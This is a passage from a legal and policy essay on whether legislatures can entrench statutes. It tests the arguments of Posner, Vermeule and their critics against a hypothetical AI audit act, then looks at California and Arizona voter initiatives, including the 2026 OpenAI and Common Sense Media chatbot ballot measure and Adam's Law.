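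Sterk (2003), in *Retrenchment on Entrenchment*, objected that this case is incoherent because Posner and Vermeule do not say whether courts should enforce entrenched laws. If a simple majority can repudiate the debt without consequence, the interest rate should hardly fall. Sterk's objection is slightly too strong, because legislators sometimes obey an entrenching clause without a court order, as New Zealand's did in 1975. But a promise that depends on the goodwill of later legislators is worth much less to a lender than one that a court would enforce.

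Politicians may also want to make commitments to each other. Every member of Congress might agree that the country has too many military bases but still fight to save the one at home. Congress dealt with this by letting an outside body choose which bases to close. Posner and Vermeule concede that this was a weak form of entrenchment, since a simple majority could have taken the decision back. This suggests that legislators can pursue the benefits of such commitments without binding anyone.

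Entrenchment can also provide stability. It can take a divisive issue off the agenda, which frees legislators for other work, and it can make the law more predictable. Posner and Vermeule point out that ordinary statutes already strike one balance between stability and flexibility by lasting until someone repeals them. A legislature that wants more flexibility can add a sunset clause, which ends a statute on a set date, and they see no reason why one that wants more stability should not be able to entrench a statute. Doran replies that neither value is always better. Commitment is attractive when a government sells bonds, but flexibility is attractive in national security, where conditions change quickly. Both considerations apply to an audit duty, because auditors need years to build expertise but the tests they run may be out of date within months.

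Entrenchment could be better for a later majority than the alternatives. Posner and Vermeule imagine a Congress that wants to show foreign enemies its resolve. It could station troops abroad that later governments would find politically difficult to withdraw, or it could pass a large military budget that only a two-thirds vote can cut. Its successors might prefer the budget. But this argument works only if the earlier Congress would otherwise have sent the troops.

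Their last reason is that different subjects may need different voting rules. They draw on the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who analysed the choice of voting rules in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Suppose a group must decide what share of its members, *k*, has to approve a decision. If *k* is small, a few members can impose costs on everyone else. The expected cost of such decisions, *E(k)*, falls as *k* rises and reaches zero at unanimity, because nobody agrees to be exploited. The cost of reaching agreement, *D(k)*, rises with *k*, steeply near unanimity because each remaining member can hold out for a better deal. The best rule makes *E(k) + D(k)* as small as possible. At that point, requiring one more vote would raise *D(k)* by as much as it lowered *E(k)*. In their chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock argue that bargaining costs are the only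 rational economic justification for accepting less than unanimity.

Posner and Vermeule conclude that the best size of majority to require will vary from one subject to another, and that a legislature can't maintain such differences if a simple majority can always remove them. The conclusion follows but gives little support to section 2. Buchanan and Tullock asked what rule people would choose for a whole class of decisions before they knew which side they would be on. Section 2 applies to decisions in only one direction, and its sponsors already know their side. The minority most exposed to exploitation by an audit law is arguably the few developers who must submit to it. Protecting them under the theory would mean making section 1 harder to pass.

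### What the US Constitution leaves open

Article I of the Constitution vests in Congress "all legislative Powers herein granted", and some scholars find a ban on entrenchment in the word "legislative". Posner and Vermeule answer that the clause separates the powers of Congress from those of the President and the courts, and does not address how to divide power between an earlier Congress and a later one. They add that the framers did not list a ban on entrenchment, though they expressly listed several limits that English lawyers knew as maxims, such as the ban on ex post facto laws, which punish people for acts that were legal at the time.

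Doran finds this argument weak because Congress has only the powers that the Constitution grants, so the absence of a ban does not create a power. Posner and Vermeule rely on the Necessary and Proper Clause, which lets Congress pass laws that help it carry out its other powers. Critics could say that a law that binds a later Congress isn't "proper", but Posner and Vermeule think that word refers only to limits found elsewhere in the Constitution. The text does little more to settle the question, and each side is relying on its own view of democracy.

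Blackstone and Alexander Hamilton defended the last-in-time rule by arguing that successive legislatures have equal authority. Posner and Vermeule reply that a rule allowing every legislature to bind its successors also treats all legislatures equally. Earlier legislatures would have more influence in practice, but they always do, because they face fewer existing laws.

Some defenders of entrenchment compare it to sunset clauses, which are widely accepted. An entrenching clause stops a later legislature from ending a statute by voting, and a sunset clause stops it from keeping a statute by doing nothing. These defenders see the two as mirror images and ask why only entrenchment should be unlawful.

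A sunset clause changes what happens when legislators fail to act, but it leaves the final decision with the majority. If section 1 expired tomorrow and 51 per cent of the legislature wanted to keep the audits, they could pass the same words again. If section 2 were binding, a 51 per cent majority that wanted to end the audits could not do so. Posner and Vermeule would say this begs the question, because they dispute that the majority should keep the final decision. Even so, the comparison with sunset clauses shows only that a legislature may make its successors do extra work, which is a smaller power than the one they want to establish.

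Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003), in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*, thought the best textual argument against entrenchment was based on the clause that lets each chamber determine its own rules. In their view, the clause gives every Congress the same full authority over how it enacts laws, so "Congress One" cannot take any of it from "Congress Two". Doran calls the argument circular. If Congress Two must be free to choose its rules, then Congress One was not free to choose lasting ones, and the clause does not indicate which freedom matters more. Chemerinsky himself had written in an earlier article that the clause does not address timing.

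A more serious objection to the example Act is that the Constitution may implicitly require each chamber to pass ordinary bills by a simple majority. If it does, a statute that demands two-thirds is invalid because it changes the voting rule, whether or not it also binds a later legislature. South Carolina's Supreme Court struck down a statutory two-thirds requirement for much this reason, according to the Institute for Justice's *State Con Law Case of the Week*. Posner and Vermeule do not try to rebut this objection, which they treat as a separate constitutional question, so a court could accept everything they argue about entrenchment and still reject section 2. An absolute ban on repeal would avoid the objection, although it would bind later legislatures far more tightly.

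Michael Rappaport and John McGinnis base their structural argument on Article V, which sets out how to amend the Constitution. They argue that a law that a later Congress cannot repeal works like a constitutional restraint, so entrenchment would let Congress amend the Constitution by majority vote. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013) calls this the "quasi-constitutive" argument. Posner and Vermeule reply that an entrenched statute differs from an amendment because it could not give Congress new powers or take away a constitutional right. They also point out that Article V itself protects each state's equal vote in the Senate from amendment without that state's consent, and ask why legislators can't bind later legislators if framers can bind later framers.

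Doran thinks Article V does not settle the question for either side, because it concerns only constitutional amendments. The reply to Rappaport and McGinnis is correct about what entrenched statutes can do, but less convincing about how people could remove them. A statute that banned its own repeal would be as hard to remove as part of the Constitution, since only an amendment could lift the ban. The example Act is easier to remove, because repeal requires two-thirds of each chamber but not the approval of three-quarters of the states.

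### Tradition and original meaning

In *Symmetric Entrenchment*, Rappaport and McGinnis (2003) also argued from original meaning that the framers built the traditional Anglo-American practice against entrenchment into the Constitution. They cited early comments by Madison that nobody had yet discussed in this debate.

A year earlier, Posner and Vermeule had found surprisingly little evidence of such an understanding. Hamilton endorsed the last-in-time rule in *The Federalist*, but he called it a "mere rule of construction", which suggests a default that a legislature could change. Posner and Vermeule also claimed support from Madison, who in a 1790 letter to Jefferson recognised a class of laws that a legislature cannot revoke at will. They read too much into the letter, because Madison's examples were public debts, and a government's duty to repay money it has already borrowed differs from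 a duty to keep a policy.

Posner and Vermeule also doubt that the tradition was uniform. The Acts that united England with Scotland, and later Great Britain with Ireland, contained terms meant to be permanent. Dicey cited later breaches of those terms as proof that Parliament cannot bind its successors. Posner and Vermeule call the same terms highly successful entrenchments because they outlived many constitutions. For example, the union of the English and Irish churches lasted from 1800 until Parliament ended it in 1869. But lasting that long is weak evidence that the terms were binding, since many ordinary statutes last 69 years simply because no majority wants to repeal them.

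Posner and Vermeule's sharpest point is that the argument from tradition contradicts itself, because its supporters say that no legislature can bind its successors but treat the practice of early legislatures as binding on later ones. The contradiction is less serious than it looks, since one can consistently believe that long practice shapes a constitution and that a single statute does not. Rappaport and McGinnis avoid the problem because they rely on the meaning of the Constitution, which the states ratified.

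Finally, Posner and Vermeule observe that Americans abandon constitutional traditions when the reasons for them weaken, as the Supreme Court did when it rejected racial segregation in schools in 1954. In *Radical Constitutional Change*, Prakash and Sunstein (2025) similarly describe moments when Americans discarded apparently settled principles as mistaken or even illegitimate. They also describe a smaller change, in which a once unthinkable view becomes respectable without becoming law. The case for entrenchment has arguably reached that stage among academics. Even if the rule against entrenchment could change, though, that doesn't show that changing it would be right.

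### Agents, majorities and gravel paths

Eule looked for a deeper reason in the relationship between voters and legislators. He saw legislators as agents of the people, with a mandate limited in time as well as scope. If an owner authorises an agent to sell her goods until December, a sale the agent makes in January does not bind her. Likewise, a legislature cannot bind voters beyond the term for which they elected it. The Constitution can bind later generations because it came from the people themselves. Ordinary statutes can outlast the legislature that passed them because the next one is free to repeal them.

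Posner and Vermeule respond by comparing a legislature to a company's board, which can sign a contract that lasts long after every director has left. Eule distinguished the two by arguing that shareholders intend boards to have this power, but voters do not intend Congress to have it. Posner and Vermeule question his basis for this claim. If shareholders want a board that can make lasting commitments, voters may want the same from their legislature.

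Nobody has shown what voters intend, so the theory can't settle the question alone. Eule also saw a problem with the idea that the people have special authority. He quoted Noah Webster, who wrote around the time of the Constitution's adoption that constitutional conventions were largely made up of the same men as legislatures and were "neither wiser nor better". Eule answered that voters chose the conventions in order to entrench something, but he admitted that this described the distinction between conventions and legislatures more than it explained it.

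In 1997, the legal scholar Michael Klarman appealed to the principle that "present majorities rule themselves". Doran thinks this kind of argument is also circular, because the later majority's authority is incomplete if an earlier one can bind it, and the earlier majority's authority is incomplete if it can't. But a majority that cannot bind its successors still governs fully in its own time, whereas a bound majority does not.

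Posner and Vermeule attack Klarman's principle by pointing out that every majority affects the future. They imagine a legislature that wants to keep bicycles out of a park. It could ban them and require a two-thirds vote to lift the ban, or it could replace the smooth paths with gravel. Both methods obstruct a later majority that wants to allow cycling, because gravel is expensive to remove, yet nobody thinks that laying gravel is unconstitutional.

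Klarman distinguishes decisions that unavoidably affect the future because they govern the present from those that try to control the future more than the present majority needs to for its own purposes. Posner and Vermeule reply that entrenchment has benefits.

The distinction survives this reply, partly because a majority that lays gravel spends its own money and has to walk on the result, while a majority that adds section 2 to the example Act gives up almost nothing unless it later wants to amend its own law. The later majority is also in a different position, since it can pay to have the gravel removed but cannot pay to get around a two-thirds rule. Posner and Vermeule's comparison with government contracts has the same weakness, because a government can usually escape a contract by paying damages.

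Klarman's principle still needs qualifying, because Congress does not legislate by simple majority even without entrenchment. A bill must pass two differently elected chambers and survive a possible veto. Law & Liberty's *Our Supermajoritarian Constitution* describes ordinary American lawmaking as a relatively weak supermajority rule.

Posner and Vermeule go further and doubt that a legislature has a single majority will. Suppose it has three equal groups. The first prefers audits, then licences, then no regulation. The second prefers licences, then no regulation, then audits, and the third prefers no regulation, then audits, then licences. Different majorities prefer audits to licences, licences to no regulation, and no regulation to audits. Every option loses to another, so the result depends on who controls the agenda. This is a real problem for anyone who equates a vote with the will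 of the people, but it does little to justify section 2, which would keep the audits in place even if 60 per cent preferred every available alternative to them.

### The risk of a lasting mistake

Roberts and Chemerinsky called entrenchment dangerous because it would let a temporary radical majority prolong its policies after the public had changed its mind. Eule argued that the later legislature usually knows more about current needs, so entrenchment stops the better-informed body from acting.

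Posner and Vermeule respond that a reckless majority can already do lasting damage. It could give the treasury to a foreign country, abolish the army or sell public land cheaply. People tolerate these dangerous powers, like the power to tax, because legislatures also use them for good. They also doubt that legislators would bind their successors without a broad consensus, since many of those successors will be the same people.

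The comparison with taxation is unpersuasive. A government can't function without taxes, but Britain and the United States have governed for centuries without ordinary statutes that bind later legislatures. The existence of several dangerous powers doesn't justify adding another. New Zealand's 60 per cent clause on water, which two parties rushed through, counts against the idea that legislators entrench only where there is broad consensus.

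The information problem is especially serious for AI, where rules written for today's models may soon fit badly. Posner and Vermeule accept that entrenchment has this problem, but reply that its severity varies from case to case and that the benefits of commitment may outweigh it. They are right, but this means their own approach gives less support to an entrenched AI law than to an entrenched promise to repay a loan.

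Interest groups are another reason for caution. Sterk argued that entrenchment invites abuse by special interests and is unfair to later generations. A company would pay more to lobby for an exemption that nobody could repeal than for one that might vanish after the next election. Posner and Vermeule answer that the company would then spend less on defending the exemption, so total spending on lobbying might not rise. Even if they are right about spending, the public would still have to live with a bad exemption for longer. AI developers who would dislike section 2 of the example Act might want the same provision in a law that shielded them from liability.

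### The symmetry principle

Rappaport and McGinnis think entrenchment can be good policy, but they propose a strong presumption that it is desirable only when it is symmetric, meaning that the legislature must pass the law under the same supermajority rule that it sets for repeal. They argue that a law that needs broad support to pass is likely to be better, which compensates for the danger of making it hard to remove. The principle also helps to identify legislators who only want to protect their current preferences, because they will often have a narrow majority.

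Suppose the example Act passes by 51 votes to 49 in a chamber of 100 members who all vote, so that a two-thirds majority is 67. If section 2 is binding, 34 members can block repeal. Even if an election raised the number of opponents from 49 to 66, they could not remove the audits that 51 members had imposed. Under the symmetry principle, the 51 members could pass section 1 as an ordinary law but should not be able to entrench it.

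If the Act passes by 70 votes to 30, it clears the 67-vote threshold that it sets for repeal, so the principle allows the entrenchment. Opponents would then need 37 more votes to repeal the audits, compared with 21 under simple majority rule.

| Members who support audits | Simple majority rule | Two-thirds for repeal only | Two-thirds for entrenchment and repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, before any law exists | Can pass the audits | Can pass and entrench them | Can pass and entrench them |
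| 51, before any law exists | Can pass the audits | Can pass and entrench them | Can pass them, but not entrench them |
| 40, after the law has passed | Opponents can repeal | Audits survive | Audits survive only if at least 67 voted for them |
| 33, after the law has passed | Opponents can repeal | Opponents can repeal | Opponents can repeal |

The principle deals well with the complaint that a narrow majority can bind future legislatures. It does much less to address Jefferson's and Eule's complaints. If 70 members pass the Act and 60 of their successors want to repeal it, the earlier legislature still prevails over the later one. A large majority can also pass a bad law. After a serious accident, 70 members might vote in a panic for badly designed audits, and their successors would need 67 votes to correct them.

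New Zealand's parliamentary rules already require this symmetry, and the water clause satisfied them. If the threshold is low, two allied parties may be enough to meet it.

Rappaport and McGinnis offer this as a theory of good policy. They still believe that the US Constitution forbids Congress from entrenching statutes, even by a supermajority. Their presumption is therefore most useful to people designing a constitution or working in a legal system that permits entrenchment.

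### The cost of changing the law

In *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*, Gilbert (2019) gives a different reason for requiring more than a bare majority. When a law changes, people must learn the new rules, make new plans and replace equipment. These transition costs reduce supporters' gains and add to opponents' losses. A majority may therefore vote for a change that makes society worse off, even if nobody acts from passion and the minority feels no more strongly than the majority.

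Suppose 100 people vote on changing a law. Each supporter gains 10 from the new law, and each opponent loses 10. If the switch itself burdens no one, a vote of 51 to 49 for the change produces a small net gain of 20. Now suppose the switch also leaves each person 3 worse off. The 51 supporters still gain 7 each, or 357 in total, so they still vote for it, but the 49 opponents lose 13 each, or 637 in total, which leaves society worse off by 280.

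More generally, let *m* people support the change and *n* oppose it, each with a stake of *b* and a transition cost of *t*. The net benefit is *(m − n)b − (m + n)t*. This is positive only if the margin of victory, as a share of all voters, is larger than *t/b*. In the example *t/b* is 0.3, so the change is worthwhile only if it wins more than 65 per cent of the vote. A two-thirds rule would be exactly right if transition costs were one-third of each person's stake.

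Bargaining could solve the problem without any special voting rule. In the example, the opponents would give up any amount below 637 to stop the change, and the supporters should accept any amount above 357. In a legislature, the opponents might offer their votes on another bill. Gilbert therefore treats entrenchment as a second-best solution for when the two sides can't easily strike a deal.

His reasoning applies to passing a law as much as to repealing one. It therefore supports something like the symmetry principle and gives no special protection to a law that narrowly passed with 51 votes. It may even count against the example Act, because setting up an audit system, with new staff, tests and reporting rules, probably costs more than closing one down. If so, section 1 should need a larger majority to pass than to repeal.

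The case for entrenchment also depends on the type of transition cost. Some costs are variable and grow with the size of the change, while others are fixed. When a sales tax rises, for example, shops must reprogram their cash registers, and the work is the same whether the rise is large or small. If costs are fixed, frequent small changes to the law are wasteful, so an outdated law needs one large revision.

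A supermajority rule tends to produce small amendments rather than large ones. Suppose most members of a legislature want much lighter audits. To reach 67 votes, they need the support of members who want only slightly lighter audits and will reject a large change. The result is a small amendment, perhaps followed by others, and everyone pays the fixed cost each time. Gilbert's *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* (2017) describes how, if opinion keeps moving in one direction, an entrenched law can eventually change as often as an ordinary law would but be less popular, because it always trails opinion.

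This is a serious problem for section 2, which covers amendments as well as repeal. Each new version of the audit rules might require every developer to rewrite its documentation and retrain its staff, however small the revision. If AI systems also keep changing in ways that make the old tests less useful, the example Act would probably produce a series of small, late and costly corrections.

### What remains outside the United States

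The arguments about Article I, Article V and each chamber's power to make its own rules concern only the US Congress. The evidence about what Hamilton and Madison meant is also evidence of law only in the United States. The objection that entrenchment bypasses a special amendment process makes little sense in Britain, where Parliament can change even constitutional rules by ordinary statute. Even for Congress, American scholars have not found a clear answer in the Constitution's text. Posner and Vermeule show that it contains no express ban on entrenchment, and Doran is right that it contains no express permission either.

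The arguments about democracy and good policy apply more widely. Posner and Vermeule show that legislatures inevitably shape their successors' choices and sometimes have good reason to commit themselves, but they do not show that a bare majority should be able to take a decision away from a larger majority. Klarman's distinction between governing the present and controlling the future remains sound, although a legislature cannot use it to determine how much indirect influence is too much.

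The example Act, passed with 52 per cent of the vote, does badly by these standards because it is asymmetric, obstructs improvements to the audits, and has no end date. A more defensible version would need two-thirds of the votes to pass, and its voting rule would expire after perhaps ten years. Eule classed such temporary protection as a form of entrenchment and thought it just as unlawful, but it would bind fewer later legislatures. The hardest choice is whether to let a simple majority amend the audits. A majority with that power could update the audits but could also weaken them until little remains. Without it, the tests may soon be measuring the wrong things.

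## Can voters or a state constitution protect an AI statute from the legislature?

In some American states they can. A legislature cannot stop a later majority from changing its statutes, but a state constitution ranks above the legislature and can limit its power to amend or repeal some laws. The constitutions of California and Arizona protect initiative statutes, which voters enact at the ballot, in this way, and courts in both states enforce the protection. In January 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, proposed using California's version for a law on children and chatbots. OpenAI shelved the plan about a month later.

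### Two lawmakers under one constitution

The parliaments of New South Wales, South Africa and Ceylon had to follow special procedures because those procedures came from the laws that gave the parliaments their power. A state constitution can go further and divide the power to legislate between the legislature and the voters. Constitutional amendments in 1911 gave California's voters the power to make statutes (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025, *AI’s New Test on California’s Direct Democracy*). The legislature can now amend or repeal an initiative statute only with the voters' approval, unless the initiative permits changes without it.

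If 52 per cent of California's voters approved the example Act, section 2 would probably weaken the protection its drafter meant to strengthen. With only section 1, the legislature could not change the audit duty without the voters' approval. A court would probably read section 2 as allowing two-thirds of each house to change the duty without that approval. Section 3 would be unnecessary, because the constitution already protects every part of an initiative, including its amendment clause.

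Voters can still repeal one initiative with another by a simple majority, and the legislature can put a repeal on the ballot by passing an ordinary bill. Klarman's complaint that entrenchment lets past majorities overrule present ones therefore has much less force here. The remaining obstacles are expense and delay. According to Klaus and colleagues, Californians had submitted 2,152 initiatives by late 2025. Of these, 19 per cent collected enough signatures to reach the ballot, and voters passed 35 per cent of those, or about one in fifteen of all initiatives submitted.

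Arizona's rule is stricter because an initiative's sponsors cannot relax it. In 1996 its voters approved the medical use of marijuana and some other drugs, and the following year the legislature blocked the central part of the measure. Voters responded in 1998 with a constitutional amendment, the Voter Protection Act, which bars the legislature from repealing a measure that voters approve. The legislature can amend such a measure only if three-quarters of each house agree and the change furthers the measure's purpose.

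The Arizona amendment also restricts the legislature's power to divert money that a voter-approved measure has set aside. This matters because a hostile majority could most easily evade the example Act by leaving the auditor out of the budget. Arizona's Supreme Court considered a similar tactic in *Cave Creek Unified School District v. Ducey* (2013). A measure that voters approved in 2000 required the legislature to raise school funding each year in line with inflation. After the financial crisis, legislators adjusted only a minor part of the formula. The court held that they had to follow the voters' instruction. Because the measure specified the increase, the court had a figure to enforce. An initiative that only required the state to fund its AI auditor "adequately" would be much harder for a court to enforce.

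### Propositions 22 and 24

In November 2020, Californians approved two initiatives with very different amendment clauses. Proposition 22 classified drivers for companies such as Uber and Lyft as independent contractors, exempting the companies from a state law that would have made many of the drivers employees. The companies spent $200 million on the campaign, according to CalMatters. The legislature may amend the measure only by a seven-eighths vote of each house, and only in ways that further its purpose.

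A seven-eighths vote requires 70 of the 80 Assembly members and 35 of the 40 senators. After the 2024 elections Democrats held 60 and 30 of those seats, so even a united Democratic Party would have needed the votes of half the Republicans in each house. A threshold this high comes close to being a surrender of power rather than a procedure. It is less serious than a similar clause in an ordinary statute would be, however, because voters can change the measure themselves.

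Drivers and a trade union challenged the measure in *Castellanos v. State of California*. California's constitution gives the legislature "plenary" power over workers' compensation, the insurance scheme for injuries at work. The challengers argued that an initiative the legislature could hardly amend conflicted with that power. A trial judge agreed in 2021 and struck down the whole measure. An appeals court reversed most of his decision in 2023, and the state's Supreme Court unanimously upheld the exclusion of drivers from the scheme in 2024. The Supreme Court reasoned that voters share the legislature's power to make law on the subject. The court did not decide whether the legislature could still use its power to bring drivers back into the scheme.

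The appeals court did strike out one part of the amendment clause. The companies had written into Proposition 22 that any law letting an organisation bargain on drivers' behalf would count as an amendment and so need a seven-eighths vote. The judges held that courts decide what counts as an amendment, and that an initiative cannot extend its own protection by calling other laws amendments. In 2025 the legislature gave rideshare drivers the right to unionise. An AI initiative that declared every later law on AI an "amendment" would probably meet the same objection.

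Proposition 24 strengthened the state's consumer privacy law. Its main sponsor, the property developer Alastair Mactaggart, had withdrawn an earlier initiative in 2018 when the legislature agreed to pass a privacy statute instead. He returned to the ballot after businesses lobbied to weaken that statute. Proposition 24 lets a simple majority of each house amend the law, but only in ways that are consistent with and further its stated purpose of protecting consumers' privacy. The measure's guiding principles rule out amendments that weaken privacy.

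The clause limits the direction in which the legislature can change the privacy law, but it doesn't require a larger majority. In 2024, for example, the legislature used an ordinary bill to clarify that the law covers personal information in AI systems that can reproduce it. A bill exempting AI developers from the law would have needed the voters' approval, even if every legislator supported it.

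A clause like Proposition 24's would partly resolve the hardest choice in designing the example Act, which is whether to let a simple majority amend the audits. Suppose voters enacted section 1 with such a clause and stated that its purpose was to reduce the risk of serious accidents. A 51 per cent majority could then require more frequent audits or replace an outdated test, but it could not exempt defence contractors or raise the size threshold until no model qualified.

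| Voter-approved law | Share of each house needed to amend it without the voters | Must the change further the law's purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| California initiative with no amendment clause | Not possible | – |
| Proposition 22 (California, 2020) | Seven-eighths | Yes |
| Proposition 24 (California, 2020) | Simple majority | Yes |
| Initiative passed in Arizona since 1998 | Three-quarters | Yes |

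### Who decides what furthers a purpose

Courts decide whether an amendment furthers a measure's purposes, and the leading California case concerns insurance. Proposition 103 (1988) cut insurance rates, required state approval for increases, and allowed the legislature to amend it by a two-thirds vote, but only to further its purposes. In 1990 the legislature exempted surety insurance, which pays out if a builder or other contractor fails to do a job. Amwest, a surety company, relied on the exemption. In *Amwest Surety Insurance Co. v. Wilson* (1995), the California Supreme Court held the exemption invalid because exempting a whole class of insurance from the rate rules did not further the measure's purposes.

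Under the court's generous standard, judges presume that the legislature acted within its power and uphold an amendment if it furthers the initiative's purposes on any reasonable reading, but they decide for themselves whether it does. In 2003 the legislature let car insurers give a discount to drivers who had kept up continuous coverage with any company, and declared that this furthered Proposition 103. An appeals court disagreed in 2005, because the discount in effect made previously uninsured people pay more, which the initiative forbade. Mercury, an insurer that had backed the change, then supported ballot measures in 2010 and 2012 to allow such discounts, but voters rejected both.

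Judges also consider whether a separate statute amends an initiative in effect. A 1996 California initiative let patients possess as much marijuana as they reasonably needed for medical use. In 2003 the legislature passed a statute that set a standard limit of eight ounces. In *People v. Kelly* (2010), the California Supreme Court held that the limit was an unconstitutional amendment where it restricted the legal defence that the initiative gave patients, even though the initiative's wording had not changed. By the same reasoning, a separate defence bill that exempted firms from voter-approved AI audits would probably be unconstitutional.

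A one-way limit is less reliable where experts disagree about which direction is safer. Suppose the legislature replaced a broad annual audit with continuous monitoring of a few dangerous abilities. Developers might call this an improvement while safety researchers call it a retreat. Under the *Amwest* standard, a court that found both views reasonable would uphold the change. The clause is therefore better at stopping open exemptions than gradual weakening through technical revisions. Litigation is also slow, and the surety exemption remained in the statute for about five years before the Supreme Court rejected it. Developers could release several generations of AI models in that time.

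Much depends on the statement of purpose. If it mentions only safety, a court has one standard to apply, but if it also mentions innovation or economic growth, a developer can defend a weaker rule as furthering that aim or attack a stronger one for obstructing it. This was one of the disputes about the 2026 chatbot measure.

### The Parents & Kids Safe AI Act

The measure began as two rival proposals. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on children's use of chatbots. Common Sense Media had co-sponsored the bill, and lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology firms had opposed it. Newsom signed a milder one, Senate Bill 243, by State Senator Steve Padilla. On 22 October Common Sense Media filed an initiative that would have barred minors from using certain chatbots, banned smartphones during the school day, and set damages for harm to children, according to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI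 and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*. OpenAI filed its own initiative on 5 December.

OpenAI's proposal largely repeated Padilla's new law, so if voters had passed it, the rules for chatbot companies would have changed little but become much harder for the legislature to tighten. Padilla objected to this in a press release from his office, *Senator Padilla Condemns OpenAI Effort to Stifle Chatbot Protections*. He said he had meant the law only as a first step, and that the proposal would require two-thirds of both houses to pass further protections. Each rival measure provided that, if both passed, only the one with more votes would take effect.

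On 9 January 2026 the two organisations announced a merged measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required chatbot companies to estimate users' ages, offer parental controls, stop targeting advertising at children, and undergo annual independent audits. The audit duty resembled section 1 of the example Act, except that it covered only risks to children and the companies would have paid for the audits. The merged measure dropped the smartphone ban and the ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk.

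#### Statute or constitutional amendment?

As filed, Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026) amends the chapter of the Business and Professions Code that contains Padilla's law and changes nothing in the state constitution. News reports disagreed about what kind of law it was. CalMatters reported that the measure would amend the constitution and needed 874,641 signatures. Padilla also assumed it was a constitutional amendment when objecting to it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

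State officials treated the measure as a statute, not a constitutional amendment. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-036* (2026) calls it a "proposed statutory initiative". The official title, in the California Secretary of State's *Child Safety Requirements For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products, Including Chatbots* (2026), ends with the words "Initiative Statute". The announcement sets the requirement at 546,651 signatures, which is 5 per cent of the votes cast for governor in 2022. California requires 8 per cent for a constitutional amendment.

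The mistake affects how strong the protection would have been. If the measure had been part of the constitution, the legislature could not have changed it without a new statewide vote. As a statute, the measure could set its own amendment rule. Section 4(b) would have let the legislature amend it by a two-thirds vote of each house, with the governor's signature, if the changes were "consistent with and further the purposes of the measure". The section mentions amendment but not repeal, so repeal would still have needed voter approval.

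#### The objection to the two-thirds rule

On 4 February, eight advocates from technology-accountability and children's groups wrote to the chairs of four legislative committees, arguing that the measure "locks in the law, even as the technology races forward" (Bennett, Haworth and colleagues, 2026). They expected extensive litigation over which changes furthered the measure's purposes, and said the rule gave developers certainty while sacrificing better protection for the public.

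The rule would have protected other provisions they objected to. The measure defined severe harm as significant physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence, which left out mental distress. Only the attorney general could enforce the new duties, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for wilful misconduct or false information. Families could still have sued under Padilla's existing law, but not for breaches of the new rules. To correct any of these provisions, the legislature would have needed 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The Democrats elected in 2024 could have reached those numbers alone, as long as no more than six of their Assembly members and three of their senators dissented.

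John Bennett, one of the signatories, told a reporter that legislators could not "just come back and change this in a year or two" if new dangers appeared. Sponsors choose their own threshold, as Propositions 22 and 24 show, although LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* presents the two-thirds rule as common to ballot measures. OpenAI and Common Sense Media could have let a simple majority pass changes that strengthened the law, as Mactaggart did.

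The measure's purposes were also open to argument. The filed text's findings say that any use of AI by children "must be safe" and that standards should keep pace with technology, but they also mention encouraging innovation and supporting economic progress. Decrypt's *Coalition Urges OpenAI to Scrap AI Ballot Measure Over Child Safety Concerns* reports that in March a second group of critics warned that the reference to economic progress could limit later legislators. Under *Amwest*, a court would probably have upheld a wider definition of harm, since it plainly served child safety. A new right for families to sue would have been riskier, because the measure gave the attorney general "exclusive authority" over the new duties and a company could have argued that the right contradicted the voters' choice.

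LAist notes that Common Sense Media, one of the sponsors, did not directly address the letter's concerns. The group replied that nowhere in the country would have a stronger law of this kind, whether voters or legislators enacted it. Its founder, James Steyer, had already told KQED that he would use whatever strategy or combination of strategies got child safety rules enacted. Common Sense Media's original announcement (2026) had also left open "quick action in the legislature" as an alternative to a November vote.

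A better reply would have been that California by default requires a statewide vote for every change to an initiative statute, so the two-thirds clause gave the legislature a power it would otherwise have lacked. The measure also required the attorney general to write regulations on how auditors should test chatbots, and officials could have revised those without a legislative vote. Both points are sound, but neither justifies requiring more votes to strengthen protections than to pass the bill Newsom had vetoed a few months earlier.

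#### From the ballot to the legislature

The state cleared the measure for signature gathering on 10 February. Two days later Encode AI and Fairplay (2026), advocacy groups that opposed it, issued a joint statement welcoming OpenAI's decision "not to go through with the ill-conceived ballot initiative". Their statement appears to be the earliest dated public record that OpenAI had shelved the measure.

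OpenAI had not formally withdrawn the initiative. In March more than two dozen organisations asked the company to do so and to dissolve its campaign committee. Adam Billen of Encode AI told Decrypt that the committee still held $10 million and that OpenAI was using the initiative as a threat in legislative negotiations. California makes this tactic possible by letting sponsors withdraw an initiative before the election, a rule legislators adopted about a decade ago to encourage compromise.

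The measure did not reach the November ballot. Instead, the legislature passed Senate Bill 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. The law requires age checks, parental controls and independent audits, and makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output. In a letter asking Newsom to sign, OpenAI (2026) said the bill built on the company's work on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act.

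It is hard to tell whether the threat of a ballot measure shaped the bill. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports tense negotiations with OpenAI. But a company spokesperson told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon had been "equally involved", and none of those four sponsored the measure. Anthropic, which does not allow users under 18, negotiated an exemption from the law's duties. Evidently, companies with no initiative to withdraw could also influence the bill.

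Because the legislature passed Adam's Law, a later simple majority can strengthen, weaken or repeal it without satisfying a purpose test. An initiative modeled on Proposition 24 would have let a simple majority strengthen the law but not weaken or repeal it, though neither OpenAI nor its critics proposed one.

### The Washington two-thirds rule

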